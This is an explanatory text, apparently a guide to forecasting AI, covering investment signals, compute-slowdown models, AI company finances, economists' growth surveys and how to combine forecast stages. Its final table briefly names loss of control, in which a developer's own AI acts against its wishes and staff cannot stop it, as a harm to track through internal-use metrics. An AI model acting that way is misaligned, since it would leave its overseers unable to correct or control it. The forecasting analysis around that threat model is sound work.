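It also matters whether the forecast counts only use in school or students' use anywhere. A school can switch off the AI features in the software it provides, but it has little control over a phone at home. Records from software suppliers could show use falling sharply in Los Angeles while surveys of teenagers showed hardly any change.

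## Forecasting investment and reading what it signals

Firms that adopt AI pay for it, and AI companies spend that revenue, plus a great deal of investors' money, on chips and data centers for the next models. Money therefore plays three roles in an AI forecast, and forecasters tend to misread each one differently.

| Role of investment | What a forecaster can learn from it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
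| Input: money buys computing power, which makes better models possible | How fast capability can grow | Expecting faster progress because spending hit a record |
| Signal: share prices and funding rounds reflect what investors expect to earn | Roughly how much profit investors expect | Reading a date for a capability into a price |
| Result: past revenue pays for part of the spending | How much customers have paid so far | Treating revenue as a count of users, or a loss as proof that the product doesn't pay |

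### From spending to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, if AI companies added computing power more slowly. Their model has two equations. The horizon Y depends on the computing power that goes into training, C, multiplied by A, which measures how much better algorithms stretch each unit of it:

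Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, that rate becomes constant only when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. More computing power therefore also leads to better algorithms.

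The rest of the argument comes from the historical record. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's horizon and OpenAI's computing power for research and development both grew at steady exponential rates. In this model that can happen only if F is a power law, so that each doubling of A × C multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D computing power

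where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiplier is about 0.9. It is a constant, so if the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. Halving the growth rate means, for example, going from quadrupling every year to doubling every year. A company could spend more than ever before and still see its models improve half as fast.

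Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, although the largest models fell slightly below the line. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited because it covers only two families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

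The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. These imply that its computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow years. If bigger models bring diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

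In November 2026, METR measured a time horizon of about a working week. At the seven-month doubling time in Whitfill and colleagues' data, the horizon would have reached that length around the start of 2028. Under their model, it can double every 3.6 months, as it has recently, only if R&D computing power grows about tenfold a year, up from a little over threefold. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's projection, in which computing power kept growing at close to its old rate.

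A more likely explanation is that AI is speeding up its own development, which the model excludes. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not labor, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without extra chips, and they state that the model is accurate only until such a process begins. When they accounted for added human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But AI labor can grow much faster than a human staff, and METR thinks AI is already the main reason for the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic.

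The forecast delays therefore depend on computing power remaining the bottleneck and OpenAI's spending following its 2025 projection. The proportional rule is still useful for estimating how much a slowdown would delay progress. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 23 months. If the growth rate of computing power halves and nothing else compensates, it takes 45 months.

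### What a valuation says about dates

A share price depends on how large investors expect profits to be, how likely they think those profits are, how soon they expect them and what return they demand for waiting. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and investors want 10% a year. That price fits either a 40% chance that the company will be worth $4 trillion in five years or a 78% chance that it will be worth that much in twelve, so a forecaster can't tell from the price alone which date investors have in mind.

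The price can also move when nobody has changed their mind about AI. If investors start to demand a 12% return, the company loses 9% of its value in the five-year case and 19% in the twelve-year case.

The LEAP panel forecast valuations in its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. The 2030 forecast implies growth of about 7% a year, an ordinary return for shares. That doesn't suggest that the median expert expected AI to transform the economy by 2030, but value per employee is hard to interpret because it also rises when a company cuts staff.

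The panel also forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the public by 2031 and superforecasters by 2033, and all three groups gave 5% by the end of 2027. The forecast depends on investment as well as on what AI agents can do, because a rush of funding could push the companies to that value before any of them had earned much. Some panelists attributed high valuations to a bubble, and others expected agents to raise revenue without more staff.

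### The argument from interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, because it depends less on any one company. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many investors held either belief, real interest rates would have to be higher to attract savings.

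A simplified calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose transformative AI arrives before a bond matures with probability p, and the repayment is then worth almost nothing to the holder, who is either very rich or dead. The bond should sell for (1 − p) of its usual price, which raises its yearly yield by

−ln(1 − p) ÷ T

where T is the number of years to maturity. A 50% chance within ten years would add 6.9 percentage points to the ten-year rate, which nobody could miss. A 50% chance within 30 years would add 2.3 points to the 30-year rate, and a 10% chance only 0.35, which would be lost among ordinary movements.

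When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly underestimating it. The calculation supports the weaker conclusion that investors as a whole weren't confident it would come soon.

Critics dispute the claim that people save less when they expect growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can bring new products as well as more of the old ones, and someone who expects AI to produce a drug that adds 20 healthy years has a good reason to save for it. The extra saving would push rates down. Fear of extinction may not raise rates much either, since someone who gives humanity a 70% chance of surviving still needs a pension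 if it does.

The large rise in interest rates since 2023 does not show that investors now expect transformative AI soon. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found government bond yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies in November. It attributes the rise in Britain mainly to higher expected policy rates, which reflect energy prices and resilient growth. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up real rates by increasing the demand for capital. That effect would come from companies borrowing to build data centers, which they might do whether AI transforms the economy in five years or only sells well.

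### What the fall in AI shares revealed

The tech-heavy Nasdaq Composite hit a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell sharply several times. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), which reposts a BBC report, describes a drop of more than 3.5% on 30 October as investors doubted that AI spending would pay off. On 5 November the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4%, after midterm voters backed limits on data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

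The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week ending 20 November, its steepest weekly fall since 2020 (Croucher, 2026, in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Stock futures rebounded sharply the following Monday.

Also on 20 November, METR published its week-long time horizon and Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster using the Nasdaq to gauge capability would have concluded that AI had its worst week in six years, though that week may have been one of its best.

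Other news moved stock prices. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites fears that the Democrats' victory would stall data centers, worries about returns, and smaller firms' trouble raising money since interest rates rose in late summer. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also reports that investors saw a premature end to the data center boom. Nvidia's shares lost 23% in the November week, although its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had quit over a personal scandal, and the shares soared when the board reinstated him.

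The pattern of losses on 5 November fits fears about construction and debt. During trading, AMD fell 15%, three data center operators each fell more than 14%, and CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, fell 12%. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell AI services to millions of customers, fell between 2% and 2.5%. If investors had decided that AI didn't work, the companies that sell it should have fallen further. But all three also have large businesses that don't depend on AI, so the pattern is only suggestive.

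Investors can also be right about profits and wrong about the technology, or the reverse. Croucher recalls the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more network than they could sell and many went bankrupt. Demand eventually caught up and the networks came into use. A 2001 forecast that the internet would fade, based on the collapse in telecom shares, would have been badly wrong.

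A fall in prices can still slow capability later, because it makes new chips and buildings harder to finance. Reuters reports a UBS estimate that possible construction pauses put about 30% of the US data center capacity due in 2028 at risk. If capacity would otherwise have grown by a third that year, losing 30% of the additions would leave the total about 7.5% smaller. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that would delay progress by less than a month. The loss would matter much more if it recurred every year, because capacity would then grow more slowly.

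### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before its shares began trading in November. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures, which show that a single revenue number gives little information about adoption.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from $11.56 billion in the second. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. At the old prices, revenue would have been roughly $17.6 billion, so use of Anthropic's models, valued at those prices, grew about 52%.

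Revenue can stay flat while AI use grows, because prices are falling. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said Anthropic could outrun falling prices if usage grew faster than the price per token declined. If prices fall fivefold in a year, as they recently have for a fixed level of performance, customers have to use five times as much AI to keep revenue level. A forecaster who saw flat revenue that year might report that adoption had stalled, even though usage had grown fivefold.

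Revenue can also rise without any new customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend nine times what they spent a year earlier. Total revenue grew about twelvefold. If the two figures cover the same customers and period, nearly three quarters of Q3 revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. Most of the growth would then come from heavier use, which wouldn't show up in a survey that asks firms whether they use AI.

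One company's revenue also depends on its rivals, since customers who switch from Claude to ChatGPT reduce Anthropic's revenue without using less AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors', and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million is also easy to misread. The company attributes it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term contracts raise the cost of serving a customer, but Anthropic needed them because it was short of capacity, which suggests that customers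 wanted more than it had planned for.

The filing also lists about $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reports that the payments extend over about two decades, which makes about $45 billion a year if Anthropic spreads them evenly, or about $90 billion a year for the first ten years if most fall then. Its revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside the total. Anthropic is therefore counting on much higher revenue. The commitments are good evidence of what its managers expect, but not of what customers want until that revenue arrives.

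### Borrowed money and circular deals

Much of the money for data centers now comes from lenders. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bond sales by the largest cloud companies will more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread to others.

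Circular financing can mislead forecasters. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The accounts show $10 billion of investment and $10 billion of revenue, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Croucher notes that Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data center loans, though it now promises to be more selective. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make underlying demand hard to gauge. Sales to companies outside the industry are therefore better evidence of whether people are paying for AI than sales between AI companies.

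### Building a spending forecast

A spending forecast should start by estimating how much lenders will supply and at what rate. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), published by the European Central Bank, cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030. Croucher reports the paper's finding that most of the largest cloud companies now spend more cash than their operations bring in. They have to borrow the difference, and some of the debt is off their balance sheets. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet AI commitments. The premium that lenders demand on these companies' bonds is a better guide to the supply and cost of that borrowing than share prices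 are.

Even $5.5 trillion may imply that spending growth will slow. If the total covers 2026 to 2030 and this year's spending is close to $1 trillion, spending in the other four years averages $1.1 trillion, which means growth of about 5% a year.

The forecaster next converts spending into computing power. Suppose spending doubled every year until 2026 and then grows 5% a year, and that a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. Because older chips keep running, total computing power would still nearly double in 2027, but by 2030 it would grow only about 1.6-fold a year. If horizons grow at the same rate, their doubling time would lengthen to about a year in 2027 and a year and a half in 2030. AI companies could offset some of this slowdown by using a larger share of the chips for research or by improving their software faster. The forecaster should also check the result against what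 Nvidia and its rivals can make, since spending beyond that only raises prices.

Electric power provides another check. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's hyperscale data centers, those of at least 100 megawatts, had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast 92 gigawatts, superforecasters 86 and the public 83, all within the agency's range of 62 to 108. The experts' forecast implies growth of 17% a year. If chips also do 40% more computing per watt each year, total computing power grows about 1.6-fold a year, the same as in the spending calculation for 2030. The panel answered a year before the midterm elections, so a forecaster should probably lower its figure to allow for new limits on construction, unless companies can build elsewhere.

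Finally, revenue has to cover the cost of this investment. If half of each $1 trillion goes on chips that last five years and half on buildings and power equipment that last 20, depreciation is $125 billion a year. A 6% return to lenders and shareholders adds $60 billion, and electricity and staff perhaps $40 billion, for a total of $225 billion. On those assumptions, $5.5 trillion of spending needs about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year.

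The data centers also serve ordinary cloud customers, search and advertising, so AI doesn't have to earn all of it. But The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and adding Anthropic's third-quarter revenue brings the total to only about $95 billion a year. To reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2030, their combined revenue would have to grow about 1.9-fold every year. That is far slower than Anthropic's growth over the past year, and slower even than its growth in its disappointing third quarter, which works out to 4.7-fold a year. But the growth would have to continue for four years, until their combined revenue equaled about 9% of what American employers now pay in wages and salaries.

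If revenue falls well short, lenders will probably notice before the data centers are finished. The forecaster then has to lower the financing estimate. Companies usually order chips and start construction a year or more ahead, so a funding squeeze in 2027 would mostly reduce the computing power available from 2028 on.

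## Combining the separate forecasts into one

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do a company's bookkeeping by the end of 2028. She thinks it will take two more years to become cheaper than a bookkeeper, and another six to reach half of the firms that could use it. Someone could report her forecast as "AI will automate bookkeeping in 2028" or "in 2036". Two people who both accept her forecast could therefore quote different dates and seem to disagree by eight years.

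### Adding up the delays

The forecast of 2036 is based on each stage starting only when the one before it has finished. In practice, stages overlap. Firms can scan paper invoices, settle who is liable for mistakes and try out weaker systems while they wait for prices to fall. If that work takes up two of the six years and firms do it in 2029 and 2030, half of them will be using the system by the end of 2034. Waymo, for example, announced its Jaguar fleet in 2018, more than two years before it opened its driverless service to the public. But preparing early wastes money if the capability comes late, so many firms wait.

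A second error makes the total too short. The forecaster's delays of two, two and six years are medians, and adding them doesn't give the median of the total. A delay can't be shorter than zero but can last for decades, so long delays add more time than short ones save. If each stage has a constant chance of finishing each month, and its length doesn't depend on the others, the median of the total is 12.2 years rather than the ten years the three medians add up to. Counting from the end of 2026, that means early 2039.

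The average total delay is the sum of the average delays for each stage. In this example those averages are 2.9, 2.9 and 8.7 years, for a total of about 14. This holds even when the delays are related, as they probably are, since heavy investment is likely to bring both the capability and the lower price early. Related delays do, however, widen the range of possible totals. The easiest way to handle all this is to have a spreadsheet draw thousands of random delays for each stage, add up each set and report the median total and the range.

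Some stages may also never finish. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of ever finishing once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has a 51% chance of finishing. At 79% each, that chance falls to 49%, so the forecast has no median date.

### What economists expect if the capability arrives

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in March 2026, asked people separately how capable AI will become and what will follow. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed it, taking about eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the full group invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little.

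Participants assigned probabilities to three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts for the United States.

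| Scenario | Probability | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Work hours assisted by AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 12.9% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 24.2% |
| Unconditional | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10.1% |

The economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their median growth forecast of 2.5% is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. These answers are consistent, since weighting their growth forecasts for the three scenarios in 2025–29 by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.47%. Most of the 61.4% is on the moderate scenario, in which they expect growth to be only 0.6 percentage points higher than in the slow one.

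The combined forecast therefore depends mostly on the economists' low estimate of AI's effects. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow adoption, pointing to the history of electrification, cars and personal computers. They also cited aging, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist only about a quarter of work hours in 2030.

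The survey defines capability more strictly than METR does. The researchers told participants to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the task as cheaply and as reliably as people do today. The 14% is therefore a forecast of both capability and unit economics, and the chance that AI could do the same things at any price must be at least as high. Adding two years to a date from these scenarios to allow for costs to fall would count that delay twice. The definition also means that high AI costs can't explain the modest growth forecasts, because economists who assumed the rapid scenario could not also assume that AI would cost more than people.

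In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the survey to its LEAP panel. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but expected 3.0% growth in that scenario instead of 3.3%. Because the two samples differ, we can't conclude that economists had changed their minds about AI. The results do suggest that a higher forecast of capability need not come with a higher forecast of growth.

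### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

The institute's researchers tested this with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is economic growth and S is the scenario. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. The first term on the right is the average spread that remains once the scenario is known. The second is the spread in expected growth across scenarios.

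Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance and would bring average growth of 4%, while slower progress has an 80% chance and would bring 2%. In both scenarios, growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the variance within scenarios is 1² = 1. Average growth across the two scenarios is 2.4%, so the variance between them is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. Uncertainty about which scenario will occur therefore accounts for 0.64 of the total variance of 1.64, or 39%. If rapid progress would bring only 2.5% growth, the variance between scenarios falls to 0.04, which is 4% of the total.

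The survey's result is close to the second case, with the scenarios accounting for 5.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030. The researchers then split each term to separate one person's uncertainty from disagreement between people.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
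| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about how likely each scenario is typically moves a growth forecast by about 0.08 points, while disagreement about growth within each scenario moves it by about 0.6 points. The researchers conclude that experts disagree much more about AI's effects than about its pace.

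The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compares published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. The estimates range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. In a passage the survey's researchers quote, he wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports almost the same range and traces it to three assumptions that people can already test.

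Both conclusions can be right because they describe different groups of forecasters. The published forecasts assume very different AI systems. The forecast of 0.07 points assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while one of 18 points assumes that it does all work within twenty. The economists in the survey disagreed much less about capability, and they all answered questions about the same three scenarios.

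The survey's researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, which biases the result somewhat because disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. But expected growth differs by only 0.6 points between them, so separating them would shift perhaps one or two percentage points of the variance, too few to reverse the finding.

A larger weakness is that about two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the merged scenario. Economists who disagree about growth under slow or moderate AI progress may be disagreeing about immigration or trade instead of AI. The rapid scenario contributes 5.6 percentage points, which is still far more than 0.3% but is weaker evidence that economists disagree about highly capable AI in particular.

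The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030. AI specialists expected 5.3% growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, while economists expected 3.5%. Some of that gap could reflect different views of how far AI will advance in the twenty years after 2030, which would support Cunningham. The researchers note that two people imagining the rapid scenario may have pictured different systems.

### Acemoglu's calculation as a chain

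Economists also build forecasts by multiplying factors. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that for small changes the gain to the whole economy is the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there.

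| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | about 53.5% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% |

The first three factors multiply to 1.24%. The fourth roughly halves that, because saving labor doesn't reduce the cost of the buildings and equipment that a task also needs. The result is less than 0.07% a year. The first factor is a forecast of capability, and the second, Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, is a forecast of unit economics. No factor covers adoption, so the calculation assumes that firms will automate everything worth automating within the ten years.

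Acemoglu thinks the true figure is lower still, at most 0.53%, because the measured savings come from tasks that AI learns easily. He has hardly changed his estimate since, putting it at about 0.55% this June, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports an October interview in which he conceded that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected but maintained that firms were slow to use them in production. So the first factor in the chain may be too low, and adoption, which the chain omits, may be well below 100%.

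Other researchers have put newer figures into the same formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) treats about 40% of the economy as exposed and assumes savings will rise from 25% today to 40% over the coming decades. It keeps the 23% figure and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which measured how much consultants, data analysts and managers gain from better models, uses an average productivity boost of 175% and estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over the decade. Replacing Acemoglu's 27% cost saving with 175% raises his result only to 4.3%, so the paper's other factors must be larger than his too. The substitution is also doubtful because a cost saving can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive makes 2.75 times as much per hour, and so spends 64%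 less time on each piece of work.

The next table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's factors one at a time, and then all together. The alternative values for the share worth automating are Li and colleagues' estimates for vision tasks.

| Change | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 40% of tasks exposed | 1.3% |
| 10.8% worth automating, because each firm builds its own system | 0.31% |
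| 99.6% worth automating, because one system serves everyone | 2.9% |
| 40% saved on labor costs | 0.98% |
| 64% saved on labor costs | 1.6% |
| 40% exposed, 99.6% worth automating, 64% saved | 14% |

The share of tasks worth automating affects the result most and is also the least certain factor, with its highest estimate almost ten times its lowest. But the factors tend to rise together, because a better model can do more tasks, makes more of them worth automating and saves more on each. Changing one factor at a time therefore understates the effect of progress in capability. Even with every factor at its highest, the gain is only about 1.3% a year. *AI Economics* (2026) describes a similar range, 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, from applying the same accounting to Anthropic's data on how people use Claude.

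The main criticism is that the formula leaves out important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but excludes the most important ones. Faster research is probably one of them. Cunningham summarizes a 2023 forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI raises output by 18% by making office workers faster and adds a percentage point to annual growth by speeding up innovation. The extra growth compounds, and its effect on output exceeds the 18% gain in less than twenty years. The formula also doesn't count products that don't exist yet, a limitation Penn Wharton's researchers admit in their own estimate.

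A defender of Acemoglu can reply that ten years is a short time for new inventions to change national output, and David's history of the electric motor supports this. This argument is weaker for longer forecasts, and it wouldn't apply to an AI that speeds up its own improvement.

Because forecasters use such different methods, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces a single framework that turns a small set of assumptions into scenarios readers can compare.

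### When the end of the chain affects the beginning

Productive AI earns revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable. Acemoglu's chain leaves out this feedback because it runs only from capability to productivity.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this loop in three parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The second turns effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates the economy's output, part of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner decides each year how much to invest and how much to let people consume.

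The rising cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly keeps the loop from running away, as do the tasks AI can't yet do, which limit the value of the ones it can. Even so, Cunningham reports that growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings.

Feedback can amplify a change in forecast AI revenue. Suppose companies spend extra revenue on chips, train better models and sell access to them, so that each increase in revenue leads to another half as large. A product that adds 10% to revenue then leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. In general, the total is the first increase divided by (1 − g), where g is the size of each increase as a fraction of the one before. If g is 0.8, the total is 50%. If g is 1 or more, growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

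Each round also takes time. If a round takes two years and g is 0.8, the 10% grows to 18% after two years (2028) and about 37% after ten (2036). A one-way chain would give 10% for both dates, which is a tolerable error for 2028 but a serious one for 2036. Borrowing shortens the delay because investors supply money before the revenue arrives, but the loop can then break if they lose confidence.

Chained forecasts fail in two other ways when changes are large. First, Hulten's theorem treats the affected share of the economy as fixed, but tasks that become very cheap may shrink as a share of spending, so that the remaining tasks limit growth. Second, if AI does much of the work of improving AI, capability can rise without extra revenue or chips, so the forecaster has to model this feedback too.

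GATE models the feedback but leaves out much of what this kind of forecast needs. It has no separate adoption stage, so it can't represent customers taking ten years to reorganize an office. It ignores data as an input and doesn't distinguish physical work from office work. Because one planner makes all the decisions, it has no competing companies and produces no wages or interest rates to compare with real ones. It also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which would make the growth it predicts too slow.

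GATE's investment figures are the only part of the model that people can already compare with the world, and they fit badly. According to Cunningham, the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, while companies are spending around $1 trillion this year. GATE calculates what society should spend if it knew the future, so the gap doesn't disprove the model, but a forecaster can't read its dates as predictions. Cunningham quotes its lead author saying that he doesn't personally expect 30% growth within ten years. GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter, for example by making chip production harder to expand and checking how far the date of full automation moves.

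### A forecast written variable by variable

A combined forecast should set a separate condition for each variable and give the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones are met. The table does this for the claim that Waymo will average at least a million paid rides a day in December 2030, which is close to a claim Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover made in 2018. At today's rate of 18 trips per car per day, that would take about 56,000 cars. The probabilities are illustrative judgments.

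| Variable | Forecast | Now | What settles it | Chance, given the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No state withdraws Waymo's permits on safety grounds before 2031 | Permits in force | Regulators' orders | 90% |
| Unit economics | Fewer than 40% of its California miles in 2029 are empty | 47.9% | California filings | 60% |
| Investment | It raises at least $10 billion more by the end of 2029 | $16 billion round and $5 billion loan in 2026 | Company announcements, Alphabet's accounts | 85% |
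| Deployment | 56,000 cars in service by December 2030 | About 4,000 | Company announcements | 35% |
| Adoption | Those cars average at least 18 paid trips a day | About 18 | Company ride counts | 65% |
| Impact | Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers earn at least 20% less in total in 2031 than in 2026 | Earnings falling | Gridwise data | 60% |

The investment figure is the price of 52,000 more cars at $150,000 each, or $7.8 billion, not counting depots. The deployment row has the lowest number because the fleet would have to nearly double every year for four years. A full version would also name a replacement source in case the California filings change.

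Multiplying the first five chances gives about 10%. The impact row is not included because it is a forecast of the effect on drivers if the million rides happen.

The 10% is too low as a forecast of a million rides, because the rows describe only one route to that number. Waymo could also get there with 40,000 cars making 25 trips a day, or with many empty miles and high fares. If the forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance of a million rides when at least one row fails, that adds 0.04 × 90%, or 3.6 points, for a total of about 14%. People who multiply the probabilities of many necessary steps often leave out the other routes, which makes their forecasts too pessimistic.

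The rows also make the forecast easy to update. If Waymo meets its goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the forecaster might raise the deployment row from 35% to 60%, which increases the probability of the main route from 10% to 18%. She should then revisit the investment row, since a company that has just quintupled its fleet will probably find it easier to raise money.

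## Choosing which variable a timeline or risk forecast should target

Few people need every row of a forecast like the one for Waymo, but even an accurate date for the wrong variable can lead to a bad decision. An insurer needs to know how many miles the cars will drive, while a city that wants to retrain ride-hailing drivers needs to know when those drivers will start to lose work.

### Working back from the decision

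A forecaster can find the right variable by starting from the decision the forecast is meant to inform. She names the harm or event that the decision concerns and traces what has to happen first. She then targets the earliest variable that, once it reaches a certain level, means the remaining steps will probably happen before anyone can stop them.

If the city wants to organize training for drivers in time, the best variable to forecast is the size of Waymo's fleet, because Waymo has to order cars well before it puts them on the road. Capability comes too early to show when drivers will need the training. Waymo's cars could carry passengers without a driver in 2020, but the company took six more years to build a fleet of about 4,000. Drivers' earnings do show the need, but by the time they fall it is too late to prepare.

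The table applies the same rule to five harms.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Variable to target | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as an engineered epidemic | A model gives real help, and someone who wants to do harm can use it | Capability, together with access | In a controlled trial, do novices with AI succeed at least twice as often as novices without it? |
| Loss of control inside a developer, when its own AI acts against its wishes and staff can't stop it | Capable agents do much of the company's work with little review | Internal use | What share of the code that agents write does a person check before the company runs it? |
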